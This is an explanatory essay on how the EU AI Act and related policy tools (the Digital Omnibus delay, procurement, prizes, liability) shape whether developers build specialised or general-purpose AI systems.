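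The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law classified systems by the risk of their use. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law's implementation, explains that legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final law, published in 2024, therefore regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can count as high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that existing safety laws require an outside body to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a medical device that needs approval from such a body. The second is to have a use that appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education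 and law enforcement.

Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and document how it works. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that the provider also defines the intended purpose in the instructions, and that deployers must keep to it. A company that buys a tool for scheduling interviews and uses it to reject applicants therefore takes on new duties.

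A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting job applications to a single file format. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the provider must document why the system is exempt and register it, and systems that profile people never qualify. Having a person make the final decision does not by itself exempt a system.

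Providers of general-purpose models have different duties. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects that the information customers receive under these duties is generic and does not reflect the risks of any particular use. A recruitment agency might learn how a developer tested its model without learning how often the model overlooks a good applicant. Wang and colleagues think this is hard to avoid because general models have no shared purpose, so regulators who write one rule for all of them can rely on little except technical properties such as size and computing power. They describe the resulting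 rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

### A product with no single purpose

A provider could try to avoid the high-risk duties by not naming a purpose. The European Commission proposes to treat a general system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses only in the terms of service would not be enough. If a company's terms forbid recruitment but its website shows a manager using the system to rank applicants, the system would still be high-risk. The Commission would also treat connected systems as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a vendor could not avoid the duties by splitting a recruitment tool into parts.

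The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. They also leave many products outside the category. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

Responsibility can also move from the original provider to a customer. Suppose a chatbot's provider has consistently excluded recruitment as a use, and a small agency writes a prompt that makes the chatbot rank applicants. The agency has changed the system's purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It now has to assess and document a system built on a model it cannot inspect, even if it wrote the prompt in an afternoon. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

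A 2026 amendment helps the agency somewhat. Legal 500 reports that the original provider must supply specified information, technical access and assistance, and that suppliers of models and components must sign written agreements. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) says that developers of general models should state clearly whether, and under what conditions, their models are suitable for high-risk systems.

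These duties still depend on knowing where one company's product ends and another's begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that existing definitions leave this uncertain when a product has many components. If the agency also fine-tunes the model and connects it to a database of applicants, the two companies may disagree about which caused a faulty ranking.

The EU also has one rule that doesn't depend on purpose alone. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm Cooley, the ban covers a provider if producing such images is the system's intended purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them from the system without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it.

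A "nudification" app would break the first rule, and an image editor with safeguards as weak as Grok's would probably break the second. A user or company that merely deploys the system breaks the ban only by using it for that purpose. The approach suits harms that a legislator can describe precisely, such as these images, but it would be much harder to apply to unfair hiring or poor medical advice, because a provider can't block an output that nobody can reliably recognise.

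### The timetable after the Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
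| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest. Legislators set fixed new dates that do not depend on the standards, so providers could face the duties in December 2027 before all the standards are ready.

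Systems already on the market get a further advantage. For example, a recruitment tool launched before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption spares firms from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid improvements.

The Omnibus lets smaller firms submit simpler documentation and caps their fines at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. For example, a small firm with a turnover of €10 million that failed to assist a customer would face a fine of at most €300,000 instead of €15 million.

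The Commission has begun to use its powers over the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had recently, whether these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Several campaign groups want the Commission to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

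### Whether specialised systems face heavier duties

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complained in March 2025 that lobbying by makers of large models had left some specialised models more restricted than general ones. They compared this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye.

They are right that two sellers can have very different duties. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants will have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while a company that sells access to a general model mainly has to document it. But the comparison with surgery fails once somebody uses the general model to rank applicants, because the high-risk duties depend on the use and so apply to that system too.

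The complaint is stronger for enforcement. An inspector can easily find a product advertised for recruitment, but not a prompt on a manager's computer. The specialist firm also probably knows the law for its own industry, while the manager may not know that writing a prompt made the company a provider. A rule that applies equally to both could therefore burden mostly the specialised product in practice.

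For now, the Act's timetable favours specialised systems. The Commission can already fine developers of general-purpose models, while developers of specialised recruitment systems have until December 2027 to meet the duties for high-risk systems. A specialised model can also fall outside the Act's strictest rules for models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model, could make it easier to develop biological weapons. ESM3's developer still seems to have no duty to assess that risk or restrict access, because the Act imposes those duties only on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

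### A preference for narrow tools and a pause in policing

Relins and Birks propose that public bodies choose explicitly between narrow and general AI. They want police to prefer a narrow tool if it could solve the problem and the data and expertise to build it exist. Otherwise, the force would have to record why it needs a general model. Writing down the reason takes little effort and gives an auditor something to challenge.

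The record could easily become a formality. A manager who has already chosen a chatbot can write "no suitable narrow tool available" on every form, and may believe it after a brief search. Vendors could also describe a general model with a fixed screen as a narrow tool, though Relins and Birks would prevent that by classifying products according to the model inside them. A force could make the form more useful by requiring a test of at least one simpler alternative. Before buying COMPAS, courts might have learned from such a test that two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending about as well.

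They also recommend that police forces pause all operational use of general models until researchers have developed ways to test the models on specific policing tasks and gathered enough evidence of how they behave. They want the testing done first because a force that has spent money on a model, retrained its staff and promised savings will find it hard to stop using it. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient. It could suspend approvals and require new tests when a vendor revised its model, and it would publish its methods so outsiders could check them.

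Relins and Birks acknowledge that general models could benefit the police, and a pause would delay those benefits. The British government has estimated that fully digitising public services would save more than £45 billion a year, but that figure covers every public service and many kinds of software, so it is a poor guide to what the police would lose. The regulator would also be expensive, because it would need some of the scarcest technical skills in the field.

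Relins and Birks argue that findings about general models transfer so poorly that each deployment must produce its own evidence "under operational conditions". If they are right, a complete pause on operational use would prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to end it. A force could partly solve this by having a model summarise current cases for researchers without showing the summaries to officers. But it would eventually have to let some officers use the model in a supervised trial to find out whether they trust the summaries too much.

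A pause could also push officers towards products the force does not control. Relins and Birks themselves note that much of the growth in public-sector use has come from individual staff. If an officer pastes a witness statement into a personal chatbot account, nobody at the force can check the result or protect the data.

They do not want the rule limited to high-stakes uses, because a minor use can become a serious one, and they suggest treating all policing as high-stakes. That avoids arguments about which police uses count as high-stakes, but it puts a tool for drafting staff rotas under the same restrictions as one that summarises child-protection files. A regulator could permit the rota tool and require new approval for any other use, but it would have to rely on police forces to report the change.

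### Buying for a stated task

A public body can influence what companies build without banning anything, by refusing to buy products that do not meet its specification. A hospital could invite bids for software that writes discharge summaries, set a maximum rate of serious errors and require every bidder to pass the same test. It could then buy whichever product offered the best value for money, whether specialised or general.

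Buyers can use standard contracts instead of each writing these terms alone. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes model clauses that a group of public procurement specialists drafted with the Commission's support. The clauses are meant to reduce the advantage a large developer has when negotiating with a smaller company. For example, a clause giving the hospital the right to test each new version would be more useful than a general promise that the product is safe.

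Testing requirements can keep small firms from bidding. If clinicians paid €80 an hour must spend 500 hours checking a product's summaries, a bidder has to spend €40,000 before it knows whether it has won. For a firm with a one-in-ten chance, the bid is worthwhile only if it expects winning to bring a profit of more than €400,000. A large company could reuse the same results in many bids. The hospital could help small firms by choosing three finalists with a cheaper test and paying the €120,000 for their full tests.

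Buyers can also choose the wrong task, which is the best objection to relying on them. An official might specify faster discharge summaries when the patients' problem is that their family doctors never receive the summaries. A vendor could then meet every term of the contract without helping anyone. Hospitals could reduce this risk by asking doctors and patients what goes wrong before inviting bids, and by paying for a small trial before signing a long contract.

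### Prizes and public funding

When the people who would benefit from a tool cannot pay for it, a government can fund its development with a prize or a grant. The government pays a prize only if a team succeeds. It pays a grant in advance, which lets a team without money take part, but it loses the money if the project fails.

A prize can require teams to spend a lot on attempts that lose. Suppose a government offers €10 million for a tool that detects a rare disease, and each serious attempt costs €3 million. Three equally good teams might enter, since each would win €3.3 million on average. A fourth would reduce the average to €2.5 million, less than the cost of taking part. The three teams would spend €9 million in total, and two would win nothing. A university group might be unable to take that risk even if it had the best idea. Small grants for early work, followed by a prize for the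 final result, would let such groups enter.

Officials can pick a poor problem, for example because it is easy to measure or popular with voters. A successful project does not prove that they chose well, because the same money might have done more elsewhere. One safeguard is to let outsiders propose problems and to publish the reasons for choosing among them. The government also has to keep the final test cases secret, or teams will build tools that do well only on those cases.

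AlphaFold is good evidence that public investment can change what developers build, since it depended on protein measurements partly paid for with public money. A fund for reducing loneliness could not count on comparable data, so it might do better to support several small trials of different approaches, including some that don't use AI.

Governments can also fund shared data, such as pooled hospital records, instead of a particular tool. A small firm could train a specialised model on the records, and a large developer could use them to improve a general one. This reduces the harm from choosing the wrong technology, but patients would have to trust the organisation that held their records.

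### Making companies pay for harm

Liability steers development by making harmful products more expensive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive holds makers of defective software and components strictly liable, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). An injured patient would need to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. Aguirre would reserve strict liability for the systems he considers most dangerous.

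Older liability rules are hard to apply to general models. Wang and colleagues explain that courts usually hold a company responsible only for harm it could have foreseen, so they do not blame telephone makers for crimes planned by phone. In American law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that proved defective. A court can apply this rule to a faulty car brake because the brake remains a separate part. But fine-tuning changes the general model, so a court may be unable to tell whether the original developer or the company that adapted it caused an error.

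Wang and colleagues still think that developers of general models should bear some responsibility, because they control what they release and a few of them supply everyone else. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, which is testing how far existing law can hold such a developer accountable for what its models and agents do.

Legal uncertainty costs companies money even when nobody wins a case, because they still pay for insurance and lawyers. Small firms may suffer most. A developer with a popular general model can insist that its customers cover any claims against it, and a five-person company will have little power to refuse. If that company goes bankrupt, an injured person may get nothing.

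Liability can also discourage testing. If a specialist firm publishes its sepsis tool's error rate, injured patients can use it as evidence against the firm. They have much less evidence against a firm that tells customers its chatbot is "not for medical advice" and never measures how it answers medical questions. Courts could correct this by treating a company's failure to run reasonable tests as evidence against it, at least for uses the company knew were common.

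### Signs that rules change what developers build

In the clearest example in this debate, Wang and colleagues describe how EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, inserting or recombining DNA directly. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and can produce crops with similar commercial advantages. These crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. The rules changed what companies developed, but not in the way legislators wanted.

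A rule that favoured "narrow AI" could have the same result if it defined narrowness by technology. Developers might divide a general model into several products, or train a model just small enough to stay below a limit on computing power. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regulating uses and their consequences. They would accept a technical limit only if rules about use were impractical, the danger was severe and plausibly came from the technology itself, and the limit did more good than harm.

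The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how they affect finished products. Some companies may be changing their products in advance, and others may be hurrying to launch before the deadline. Researchers could record now which recruitment tools are on sale, what models they use and whether their makers publish error rates, then repeat the survey in 2029. Relins and Birks's proposals are further from being tested, since they say no country has the kind of regulator they describe.

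In the meantime, economists can predict how developers might respond. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if companies sell them. Qiu and colleagues analyse such exemptions with a mathematical model in which a regulator decides how open a general model must be to qualify and how much a developer pays if it falls short. If opening the model enough would cost a developer €3 million and complying with the rules for closed models would cost €2 million, the developer keeps it closed. If compliance would cost €4 million instead, the developer opens the model, often only as far as the exemption requires. Whether a stricter threshold or a higher penalty has more effect depends on how good the model already is.
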